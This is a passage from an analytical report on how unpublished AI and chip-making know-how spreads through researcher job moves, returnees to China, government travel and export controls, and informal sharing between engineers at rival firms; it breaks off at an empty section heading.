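The best-known researchers have continued to change labs. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic. Weeks later, Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, the startup she had co-founded with Mira Murati, and was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. Axios counted her as the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year.

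Two private firms have tried to measure the wider movement of staff. The venture capital company SignalFire (2025) estimated the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still with their employer two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Fortune (2026) reported that the data firm Zeki compared hires with departures among researchers and advanced engineers.

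| Company | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires for each departure (Zeki, in Fortune) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

If departures were spread evenly over time, OpenAI lost about 18% of these recruits a year and Anthropic about 11%. These figures mostly predate the intense competition for hires in summer 2025. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left, but that ratio later fell to two.

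Where people go is more useful for understanding how techniques spread than the ratio of hires to departures, which mostly reflects growth. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Together, these three companies hired 60% of those who left, and they have the chips and staff to use what the new hires knew.

SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. A difference in lab size alone can produce such a ratio. If one lab has 4,000 engineers, another has 500, and 1% of each staff leaves for the other in a year, 40 people move one way and 5 the other. That is a ratio of eight to one, even though engineers at both labs are equally likely to leave. SignalFire expected some imbalance because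 DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving team, but found the scale striking.

Researchers told Axios that, besides money, they cared about computing power, influence over what a lab builds and freedom to pursue their own approach. Some want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a stock-market listing, and some fear that AI will automate their work and end their bargaining power. A lab with more chips tends to attract more experienced people, which makes it harder to tell how much each contributes to the lab's success.

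### Meta's hiring campaign

Meta's case is the closest to a test of what know-how adds, because the company already had money and chips. Cottier thinks a shortage of experienced engineers had slowed its effort to copy GPT-3. In the summer of 2025, Meta set out to hire such engineers for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. OODA Loop reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made the offers himself to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. He also hired the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

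Wang and colleagues cite reports of pay packages worth $200 million to $500 million. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports top pay of up to $500,000 in 2017 and more than $700,000 for leading software engineers around 2023. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers, saying this would be unfair to equally talented colleagues who had not received one. OpenAI's response included retention bonuses.

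More than a year later, Meta had still not caught up with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, even though it had enough money and chips. This is evidence that hiring individual researchers from the leading labs isn't enough to catch up with them.

It is weaker evidence that the recruits brought nothing useful. The leading labs improved a great deal in the meantime, so Meta could have gained a lot from its recruits and still be behind. Nobody knows how its models would have turned out without them. Wang and colleagues cite Meta's layoff of more than 600 people from its AI division in October 2025 as a sign that talent alone does not produce capability. But the layoffs came only months after the hiring drive, which was too early to judge what the recruits could do.

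The patent studies suggest two reasons why Meta's recruiting campaign might have achieved less than its cost implied. First, if recruits mainly use their own ideas, a company benefits only while they stay, and several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Second, researchers from different labs have learned on different systems, with different code and colleagues, so each may know how to run only part of a process, the rest of which remains at their former lab.

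### Labs founded by leavers

People who leave a lab together to start a company can keep more of their team intact, but they begin without the old lab's code, data and chips. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI all started this way, though with very different amounts of funding.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up the company in 2021. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and several of the others had worked with him on GPT-3. They raised $124 million that May and $580 million the following year. Rethink Priorities estimated that an experienced team needed about $10 million to replicate GPT-3, far less than even the first round. Few other groups had the necessary experience at this stage. Anthropic's founders had as much of it as anyone, and that know-how is the best explanation of their quick start.

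The techniques Anthropic's founders remembered can't explain why the company is at the frontier in 2026. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months throughout, techniques from five years ago would need about 180 times as much computing as today's. Anthropic must have replaced almost everything specific that its founders remembered, through its own research and that of later recruits. This took billions of dollars from investors, including Amazon and Google, most of which went on computing. The founders' more lasting contribution was probably their judgement about which research to fund and a reputation that attracted other researchers.

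Arthur Mensch of DeepMind and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix of Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. By June they had raised €105 million, and in September they released Mistral 7B, which beat a Meta model almost twice its size on Mistral's own tests. Lample and Lacroix had worked on Meta's first Llama model, and Mensch on an influential DeepMind study of how large a model should be for a given amount of computing. They built Mistral 7B in only five months on a small budget, so this experience must have helped a lot.

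But the knowledge the founders used may not have been secret, since Meta had published a paper on Llama and DeepMind had published the study. Beyond what was in the papers, the founders had practice in making the methods work. Mistral has remained behind the frontier labs and has much less money than they do, which suggests that the same know-how helps a company less as models become more expensive.

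Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, with a founding team from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, among others. The company released its first Grok model that November, and the team's experience helps explain how it did this in four months. In 2024, xAI built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips, and in February 2025 it released Grok 3, which rivalled the best models of the time on several tests. That improvement owes more to computing power and Musk's ability to raise billions of dollars for it than to the team's experience, although keeping so many chips busy on one training run also takes rare skill.

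All three companies had experienced founders, so we can't tell from them how far money alone would have gone. They are also well known because they succeeded. Thinking Machines had experienced founders and plenty of money too, but has struggled to keep its founders. Among the successes, experience seems to have mattered most for how quickly a company built its first good model, and computing power for how far it went afterwards. The founders' skill would probably have given them much of that early speed even if they had forgotten every unpublished detail of their old employers' systems.

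## Researchers who change countries

Anthropic, Mistral and xAI all began with people from leading labs. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese follower, apparently did not, so its staff's backgrounds are a useful test of how much a follower in China depends on people who learned the work in the United States.

### The people behind DeepSeek's papers

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of everyone credited on DeepSeek's first five papers, using OpenAlex, a public catalogue that links researchers to the institutions named on their publications. In June 2026, Zegart and Johnston extended the study for the Hoover Institution to cover two more papers, including the one on DeepSeek's V4 model.

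| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever affiliated in China | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Five or more years in the United States | 9 | 13 |

Most of the American stays were short. In the first study, 31 of the 49 authors with an American affiliation had it for a single year.

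In the update, 70.3% of the authors who had moved internationally were now in China. Everyone in the sample had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so this figure doesn't show what share of Chinese researchers go home. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers work in America, 50 of them return, and all 50 join the same company. A study of that company's staff would find that all its American-trained researchers had come back, although 95% of the original group had stayed. The update also found that the length of an American stay did not predict whether someone returned, but it included only 13 long stays and so was unlikely to detect a link.

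An affiliation is weak evidence of what somebody knows. In a year at an American university, a researcher can learn published methods, good habits and whom to ask for help, but seldom a frontier lab's unpublished techniques. The first study lists 65 American institutions, most of them universities, hospitals and research organizations. The list includes Google and Intel once each, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

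Some of the entries look wrong. Zegart and Johnston describe DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as having moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but according to published profiles he studied at Zhejiang University and then ran a hedge fund in China. They list a Minghua Zhang with more than a decade at Stony Brook University in New York, where an atmospheric scientist has the same name. Other authors have apparent ties to a children's hospital and a drug company. The catalogue has probably merged different people who share a name. Such errors mostly give people foreign careers they never had, so the true share of home-trained staff may be higher than 54%.

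The catalogue can also miss jobs because it relies on publications. If a researcher spent two years at a lab that published none of their work, the catalogue would have no record of that job. Such researchers are the most likely to know unpublished techniques.

Even so, DeepSeek's staff list is evidence against returnees being the main route. If the company had depended on people from American frontier labs, at least some of its leading authors would probably be known to have worked at one, since such careers attract attention. Most of the team must have learned the work in China, from papers, released models, their own experiments and each other.

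A few people on the list could still have brought something important. Thirty-one researchers worked on all seven papers, and only ten of them have a purely Chinese record, so this core group has more foreign experience than the team as a whole. Even one of them could have helped the whole team through shared training code.

### Those who stay and those who return

A study of how many researchers return to China has to start with researchers in America. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, takes this approach. Of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at an American institution in 2019. In 2025, 87 of those 100 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were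 elsewhere.

Ten departures in six years is less than 2% a year. OpenAI lost about 18% a year of the recruits SignalFire followed, counting moves to any destination. So a job move is far more likely to carry a technique from one American lab to another than to a Chinese lab. But the sample with ten departures is small and includes many academics, who may move for different reasons than people at a frontier lab.

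Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, cites broader government data showing that 83% of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2017 and 2019 were still in the United States in 2023. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* quotes Sheehan calling America's record of keeping Chinese AI talent "honestly quite surprising".

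Even if only a small share of researchers return, the effect can be large, because one of them may found a company. Yang Zhilin, one of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten returnees, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The other nine included another founder, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors.

| Researcher | Work abroad | Work in China |
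|---|---|---|
| Yang Zhilin | Doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, with widely cited research papers | Founded Moonshot AI in 2023 |
| Song-Chun Zhu | Computer vision at the University of California, Los Angeles | Moved in 2020 to lead a new AI institute in Beijing |
| Wu Yonghui | Machine translation and later Gemini at Google | Joined ByteDance in 2025 to lead its AI research |
| Shunyu Yao | AI agents at OpenAI | Joined Tencent in 2025 and leads its work on foundation models |
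| Yonglong Tian | Computer vision and generative models at Google and OpenAI | Joined Tencent in July 2026 and heads its work on models that handle images as well as text |

Yang and Zhu came from universities, where most of what they learned was public. As with Anthropic's founders, Yang's judgement has probably stayed useful longer than any specific technique he brought with him.

The other three came from frontier labs and had probably seen unpublished work. TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026) reports that Tian answers directly to Yao, so two people who have worked at OpenAI now direct part of Tencent's research. As with Shazeer's move to OpenAI, their hiring alone is not evidence that either disclosed a secret.

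Once someone has brought know-how into China, it can spread further when people change jobs within the country. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main AI team, Seed, in about a year, and roughly 30 of them went to Tencent, according to *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

Chinese recruiters speak openly of buying "recipes", according to *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article from the financial news site 华尔街见闻. Its best example is Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5, who moved to Moonshot AI and became an author of the Kimi K3 report. An industry insider said his main contribution was to post-training for coding agents, a known strength of Zhipu. This case is closer to a traceable transfer than anything in the patent studies, but it rests on one unnamed source, and Moonshot might have done the same work without him.

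The supply of Chinese researchers who have never left is also growing. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports on a study which found that 41% of NeurIPS 2025 authors worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% three years earlier. Because American frontier labs publish so little, a count of authors probably misses many of the people who know their best techniques. But it suggests that Chinese companies can now find plenty of capable researchers at home, which makes each returnee less necessary.

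### A longer record in chip-making

Chip companies have worried about departing engineers for decades. The most famous is Liang Mong-song, who joined TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, in 1992 and became one of its senior research directors. He left in early 2009, taught in South Korea, and formally joined Samsung in July 2011, after his two-year non-compete expired.

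TSMC sued Liang. An analysis it commissioned found that Samsung's transistors had grown more like TSMC's with each generation. In 2015, Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung was already selling chips with a new type of transistor, shaped like an upright fin, and had begun mass production a few months before TSMC.

In October 2017, Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which was struggling to make 28-nanometre chips well. Two years later it was producing 14-nanometre chips. Liang submitted a resignation letter in December 2020 but stayed at the company. He wrote in the letter that his team had advanced five generations, from 28 to 7 nanometres, in about three years, and that other companies would have needed ten or more. Huawei later used SMIC's 7-nanometre chips in a phone.

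Liang changed companies twice, and both new employers advanced quickly, which is unusual. This suggests that an experienced leader can save a capable follower years. How many years is unclear, because Samsung had its own research on the new transistor, and SMIC had generous state support and more than 2,000 engineers working under Liang. Even with his experience, SMIC did not catch up with TSMC, partly because export controls kept it from buying the most advanced machines for printing chips. AI followers short of computing power are in a similar position.

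South Korean prosecutors have traced memory-chip know-how from Samsung to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese company founded in 2016. In 2023 they arrested a former Samsung manager on suspicion of passing memory technology to CXMT. A court sentenced him to seven years in prison in February 2025. In December 2025, prosecutors charged ten more people. They alleged that one Samsung researcher had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps into a notebook by hand before he left for CXMT, and that the company then recruited more Samsung staff to make the process work. According to the prosecutors, Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) on developing the technology.

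If the allegations are right, CXMT needed experienced people as well as the written recipe, much like the laboratories in Collins's laser study.

Two differences limit the comparison with AI, and they have opposite effects on how much useful knowledge a researcher can take to a new employer. Many AI techniques are much shorter than a manufacturing process, so a researcher can remember one without notes. But a chip process stays valuable for years, while most AI recipes would be badly out of date by the end of a two-year non-compete like Liang's.

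### How China restricts its researchers

China now treats the movements of leading AI researchers as a state concern. In March 2025, soon after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous, some of the company's staff began to hand in their passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says the formal reason was their possible access to state or commercial secrets. Officials also warned AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States. They feared that visitors might leak information, that American companies might buy Chinese technology, or that the American government might detain executives as bargaining chips.

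*China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) recounts a May 2026 Bloomberg report that the controls had spread to other private companies. Founders, researchers and executives doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. China had long imposed such rules on academics and managers of state-owned companies, but not on private AI firms. That spring the government had also ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China and based in Singapore, and stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving China.

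By late September, the approval requirement covered the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, notes that the requirement was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether every restricted person's family needed approval.

Three sets of written rules now stand beside this informal system:

- Outbound investment rules, in force since 1 July 2026, restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad, giving technical guidance across borders or arranging training there, where this involves technology that China does not allow them to export. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, by Alexander Yen, describes them.
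- Exit rules, in force since 15 September, allow the authorities to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken the rules on technology exports, as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports. Anyone who commits an offence abroad may lose the right to leave for between six months and three years after returning.
- Draft export controls, proposed in October, would cover 23 AI-related technologies. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), they would apply to the transfer of a model or its installation on foreign servers, but not to foreigners' use of it through a website or app.

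The October draft covers technologies, but combined with the other rules it could also restrict people. China's general regulations on technology exports already count technical services as a form of export. An engineer who explained a listed method to a foreign company might therefore need a licence, and might lose the right to travel if they did so without one. It is hard to predict how far officials would apply the rules in this way. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told the news agency AFP that outsiders will understand the exit rules only once there are cases.

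Travel controls are easier to enforce if the important group is small. One headhunter in the Chinese article on pay estimated that about 200 people in the country can lead large-scale pretraining. But The Next Web expects the controls to expand to several thousand researchers, who would be much harder to supervise.

These controls mainly protect Chinese labs' know-how, but they may also reduce what those labs learn, because researchers who cannot travel miss conferences and conversations abroad. A Chinese researcher at OpenAI considering an offer from Tencent must now take into account that the whole family may need permission to leave China again, so Beijing's rules could also keep some know-how inside American labs.

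### Visas and deemed exports

The United States controls who may enter the country and what foreigners may learn there, but it does not stop its researchers from leaving for a better job.

Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support the Chinese military's use of civilian technology. Other applicants have faced long delays. Carnegie Endowment's *Trump Era Policies Toward Chinese STEM Talent* describes how several policies of the first Trump administration made it harder for Chinese science and engineering students and workers to come or stay. The second Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, the main permit for skilled foreign workers.

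Refusing a researcher a visa protects an American lab's techniques by keeping that person from working there and learning them. But the lab also goes without the researcher's work, and a Chinese company might benefit from it instead. According to KrASIA, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities.

American "deemed export" rules apply after a foreign researcher has arrived in the country. If a company there shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee, the law treats this as an export to the employee's home country, and the company may need a licence. The rules exempt permanent residents and people with asylum, as well as published information and ordinary academic research meant for publication.

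The rules matter most to chip companies, because the list of controlled technologies covers the design and manufacture of advanced chips in detail. It has covered language model training much less, so an AI lab could usually explain its training methods to a Chinese employee without a licence. The Biden administration tried to add the weights of the largest closed models in January 2025, but in May the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule.

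Broader controls on training techniques would be hard to follow, because a lab would have to decide which of its thousands of small experimental results were controlled and then keep them from colleagues at the next desk. The rules also stop restricting what a lab shares with anyone who becomes a permanent resident. If that person later moved to China and used a controlled technique there, it would still be an export, but officials would be unlikely to notice.

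Since October 2022, the United States has required its citizens and permanent residents to have a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Within days, several Chinese chip companies lost American staff. No similar rule covers ordinary AI research jobs in China.

### When pressure drives people away

Pressure meant to keep foreign-born scientists from taking their knowledge abroad can lead them to do so. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The American government held him under partial house arrest for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the development of the country's first missiles.

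The China Initiative is a recent and better-studied example, which the Department of Justice started in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and ended in February 2022 after several prosecutions of academics collapsed. In 2021, MIT Technology Review collected 77 of its cases and found that only about a quarter included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. Many others involved researchers accused of not disclosing Chinese ties on forms.

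*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Some 72% did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. *Reverse Brain Drain?* (2024), a brief from Stanford University's Center on China's Economy and Institutions, found that departures of Chinese-born scientists rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, and that two thirds of those who left went to China.

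But departures were already rising before 2018, and Chinese universities were offering better pay and laboratories throughout. The pandemic also disrupted careers and family life. The 75% is therefore an upper limit on what the Initiative caused, unless departures would have fallen without it.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this problem by comparing ethnically Chinese students with others over the same years. Between 2016 and 2019, the Chinese students became 16% less likely to start a doctorate in the United States, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead, so China did not gain everyone the United States lost. The study measures the effect of rising tensions in general, not of the Initiative alone.

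All three concern universities, where most research is public. AI researchers may have reacted less. The researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed lived through the whole Initiative, and 87% were still at American institutions in 2025, close to the long-run rate of about 90% for Chinese doctoral graduates. The effect may be stronger on people who never come. Sheehan and Zhuang see signs that more of China's best students are staying at home.

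China's restrictions could backfire in the same way. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) reports Bloomberg's suggestion that people who hope for an international career have a reason to leave before they become important enough to need permission. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told a Singaporean newspaper that in keeping talent, "carrots are more important than sticks". No study has yet measured whether the travel rules have led people to leave early.

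The reply is that some losses are worth accepting. Most researchers who leave take general skill and knowledge that soon goes out of date. A single employee with access to a frontier lab's current files could give away far more. The Justice Department alleged that Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, did this. If pressure raised departures among 1,000 researchers from 17 a year to 30, and the 13 extra leavers knew only published methods, a government might accept their loss to prevent one such theft.

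This argument holds only if the pressure prevents thefts, and there is little evidence that the China Initiative prevented many. Checking disclosure forms at universities does not stop an engineer at a private lab from copying files. The case for restrictions is much stronger when they apply to particular jobs. Simon, who thinks broad limits harm the United States more than China, still wants tighter controls in sensitive fields with military uses. Yen, who rejects Chinese-style travel bans, suggests that people trained in strategic work at public expense could be asked to observe a cooling-off period or report their later jobs.

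Such conditions would affect perhaps a few hundred people at the frontier labs and could apply regardless of nationality. They would also have covered Liang Mong-song. His employer imposed a cooling-off period, but his knowledge was still very valuable to Samsung when it ended.

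## Private conversation and conferences

A cooling-off period applies only to people who leave. A researcher who stays can still explain a technique to a friend at another lab, and the employer may never find out. In some industries, employers know about such conversations and tolerate them because they expect to learn something in return.

### Why engineers help competitors

In *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), the innovation researcher Eric von Hippel studied American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. He interviewed managers at eleven of the roughly 40 companies in the business: the four largest, six picked at random, and Quanex, which he added because others had told him it behaved differently.

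All ten companies in the main sample regularly traded unpublished know-how with other firms, sometimes with direct rivals. Some trained a competitor's workers for free or sent their own people to help set up an unfamiliar machine.

The trade usually began with a phone call. Engineers met other specialists at professional meetings and remembered who was good at what. An engineer who got stuck would call one of them, who might work for a competitor. If the answer was vital to the specialist's company, the specialist refused. If it was merely useful, and the caller seemed likely to know something the specialist would need one day, the specialist helped, and might even run a simulation for the caller. Nobody kept a record of these favours, but the caller felt obliged to return them.

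In one of von Hippel's examples, an aerospace engineer couldn't make a part precisely enough from a new composite material. A colleague at a rival firm told him by phone which mould design and temperatures worked. Without that advice, his company would have kept scrapping parts for a while, or he would have found the answer himself. The advice saved time and money but did not change which company was ahead.

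Top managers in the steel industry knew about the trading and approved. A manager at Bayou Steel said the amount of information shared "depends on what the other guy knows". Von Hippel notes that Collins had found the same attitude among the laser builders, nearly all of whom preferred to share information with laboratories that had something to give back.

The custom is not universal. In pilot interviews, von Hippel and his students found it widespread among aerospace companies but rare or absent among firms that make parts from powdered metal. In some industries, engineers traded more secretively than in steel. Quanex told von Hippel that it had nothing to learn from the minimills and that its real competitors, the makers of specialty steel, kept their secrets.

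### When sharing pays

Von Hippel explained the pattern with a simple model. In it, a piece of know-how is worth R to a company even if a rival has it too, and an extra ΔR while the rival doesn't. Two companies each have one such piece, and each can share it or keep it secret. The table gives the first company's payoff.

| | The rival shares | The rival keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| The company shares | 2R | R |
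| The company keeps quiet | 2R + ΔR | R + ΔR |

In a single exchange, a company always does better by keeping quiet, whatever its rival does. If both keep quiet, each gets R + ΔR, and if both share, each gets 2R. When R is larger than ΔR, both would do better by sharing, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. People who expect to deal with each other again can still cooperate, because anyone who only takes will soon stop getting answers. When ΔR is larger than R, both companies do best to keep quiet.

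In an AI version of this, with invented figures, Anna and Ben are researchers at rival labs. Each knows a different fix for a fault that ruins some training runs. A fix saves a lab $2 million a year if the other lab also has it, and $2.5 million if the other lab doesn't. Each lab therefore saves $2.5 million a year if Anna and Ben say nothing, and $4 million if they swap, because it then has both fixes.

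Now suppose Ben also knows a method that makes his lab's model clearly the best on the market. The method would be worth $20 million to each lab if both had it. While only Ben's lab has it, it is worth another $100 million because customers switch to the better model. If Ben trades it for Anna's small fix, her lab goes from $2.5 million to $22 million, while his falls from $120 million to $22 million. Even if Anna had an equally good method to offer, a swap would leave each lab with $40 million instead of $120 million. A lab gains from an exchange only if what it receives is worth more than the exclusivity it gives up. If Ben follows his employer's interest, he will talk freely about small fixes and change the subject when Anna asks about the method.

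The value of exclusivity also changes with time. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel that they normally shared most things, stopped when a big government contract was coming up, and resumed once somebody had won it. A rival could have worked out the same know-how independently, but not before the deadline. By the same logic, a lab has most to lose from sharing a technique in the months before it launches a model, and little once its rivals are about to find the technique themselves.

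This assumes that engineers can tell what is valuable, and sometimes they can't. One minimill had a minor rolling innovation that let it make a shape no other minimill could. The shape brought in an extra $140 a ton at a time when ordinary wire rod cost about $284 a ton to produce. The company kept the innovation to itself for several years, until its production staff explained it to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department. An AI researcher could easily make the same mistake, since a change that looks minor in a small experiment may matter a great deal at full scale.

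Von Hippel suggests that some engineers also help people at other companies partly to improve their chances of a job there. He thinks this need not hurt their employer, because companies don't want to hire someone who gives away vital secrets. But the favour is owed to the engineer, not the employer. If Ben changes labs every few years, Anna may return his favour when he already works for someone else.

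### A survey of steel managers

Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, tested the theory by surveying technical managers at American minimills and specialty steelmakers. His questionnaire reached 448 managers, and 294 gave usable answers. In the previous year, 83% of the respondents had given technical information to someone at another steel company.

To learn how the requests managers granted differed from those they refused, Schrader asked half of the managers about the last time they had helped and the other half about the last time they had refused. In the second group, about a third of the managers who had received any requests had refused none all year.

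The managers mostly behaved as the theory predicts. The best predictor of whether they would help was whether they expected it to improve their chances of getting help later. They were also more willing to answer people from technically strong companies, and to give information that was easy to get elsewhere. They were less willing when the other company was a competitor or the information was important to their own company. Even so, 29.4% of the requests they granted probably came from direct competitors, which sold similar products to the same customers. Friendship had no clear effect on the answer, though it may well affect whom people ask.

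Managers whose companies took part in this trade rated their employer's economic success at 5.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.7 at companies that did not. This is weak evidence that talking helps a company succeed, because the ratings are the managers' own opinions and a successful company has more to offer in a trade.

People who describe their own decisions may also make themselves look more loyal than they were. Schrader warned that the pattern might differ in industries where people change jobs often and where it is hard to connect one employee's work to the company's results, and both are true of AI labs. Their researchers may have less reason than a steel manager to protect their employer, unless they own enough of its shares for its results to matter to them.

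### Talk between AI labs

Evidence about AI labs consists mainly of individual accounts. One of the more specific is *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research and frequently talks to staff at the frontier labs. He writes that people he knows through safety work usually tell him only what their employers would approve of, but other researchers occasionally volunteer what look to him like leaks of important proprietary information. He also often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another.

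He was present for these conversations, but the gossip he heard was second-hand, and he gives no details of the leaks. He also does not build competing models, so researchers may tell him things they would keep from a rival.

Steel managers told Schrader that their industry had a norm against passing one company's information on to a third company. Someone asked for it should refer the third company to the source instead. If staff at one AI lab pass on what they have heard about another, such a norm is weak or absent among AI labs, and a secret can spread well beyond the people its owner chose to tell.

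Rumours don't always spread, though. Shlegeris has heard that when OpenAI was keeping quiet about how it trained its first reasoning models, it wrongly assumed that the other companies already knew. This is hearsay, but the technique was one of the most valuable of recent years. He also reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew how large a model should be for a given amount of computing before DeepMind published its study on the question. He doesn't say whether somebody had told them or they had worked it out themselves.

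An unnamed commenter under the post wrote that, as they understood it, much more information flows between labs than from labs to open-source developers. The commenter gave no example or source, so this is hearsay too. It is plausible because people at frontier labs have more to offer each other, and the steel managers preferred to help those who knew a lot. But Buck Shlegeris himself, who puts an insider's overall head start at about two and a half months, believes that little was ever widely known across the frontier companies but not public. Both could be right if most secrets pass between a few friends and go no further.

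Open developers have also had such help. The GPT-NeoX-20B team did, but by early 2022, when the labs published much more than they do now.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts about 44 ways an outsider could obtain a lab's techniques. The experts rated spying through people, and other routes that don't involve hacking, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. The RAND team counts employees who reveal too much in casual conversation, in conference talks or at social events among the major risks, and doubts that technical controls alone can deal with them. These are judgements about what would work, not evidence of how often techniques have leaked this way.

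### What a conference adds to a paper

Anyone can read a conference paper at home, usually for free, but a visitor to the poster session can ask the author what else the team tried, whether the improvement held up in larger models and which setting caused the most trouble. The author can ask what the visitor is trying to do, and may then mention a detail that neither would otherwise have thought important. The laser builders Collins studied could not get such details from written sources.

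Conferences also lead to conversations elsewhere. Von Hippel cites a study of 102 companies in Ireland, Spain and Mexico by Thomas Allen and colleagues. It found that about 23% of the important information behind each company's most significant recent change came from personal contact with apparent competitors. Typically, a manager went to a trade show abroad and a foreign company invited him to visit its plant, where he saw a technique that he later introduced at home.

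At the 2017 NeurIPS conference, 84 sponsors contributed $1.76 million, according to figures cited in *Like Stars* (Baruffaldi and Poege, 2024). Google had 75 papers there, more than any other institution. Sponsors get a booth and other chances to meet people. They use these partly to recruit, which gives researchers who hope for an offer one more reason to sound knowledgeable.

The effect of such meetings is hard to measure, because good papers get into good conferences and would attract attention anyway. In 2012, a hurricane led the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting less than 48 hours before the start, when the programme of about 3,000 papers was already complete. De Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, compared those papers with papers from earlier years and from a similar meeting that went ahead. They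 estimate that a meeting raises a paper's chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points, or about 40%. Participants could still look up each other's titles in the printed programme, so the difference comes from the meeting itself.

*Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2018) found that the same cancellation reduced by 16% the likelihood that a participant later wrote a paper with another participant.

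Baruffaldi and Poege studied computer science, a field closer to AI. Their data cover 6,846 conferences held between 1996 and 2010, and 4,800 companies that took part. They asked whether a company's patents were more likely to cite a paper if it had been presented at a conference the company attended, rather than at a similar conference it did not attend. To separate the effect of meeting from the appeal of the paper, they used airline routes. A direct flight makes a scientist more likely to attend a particular conference, but it doesn't make the paper more useful to a company.

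Companies used more of the work presented at a conference only if they took part intensively. The effect was largest for those that both presented several papers and sponsored the event. Companies that sponsored without presenting showed no measurable gain. Gains were also larger for companies in scientific hubs and for those already active in research.

Researchers writing on the London School of Economics blog site (2023) compared the personal schedules of 2,404 people at 25 computer science conferences with their later publications. Attendees learned a lot from the talks, and a sizeable part of it was on subjects they had not meant to learn about.

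All of these studies count citations or joint papers, which are public, so they can't detect an author privately telling a visitor which approach to avoid. They do establish that spending a few days in the same building changes what people know and whom they work with, even when the papers are available to everyone. Unpublished knowledge probably spreads this way too, although employees of frontier labs, unlike political scientists, have been told to keep quiet.

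### Who is left out

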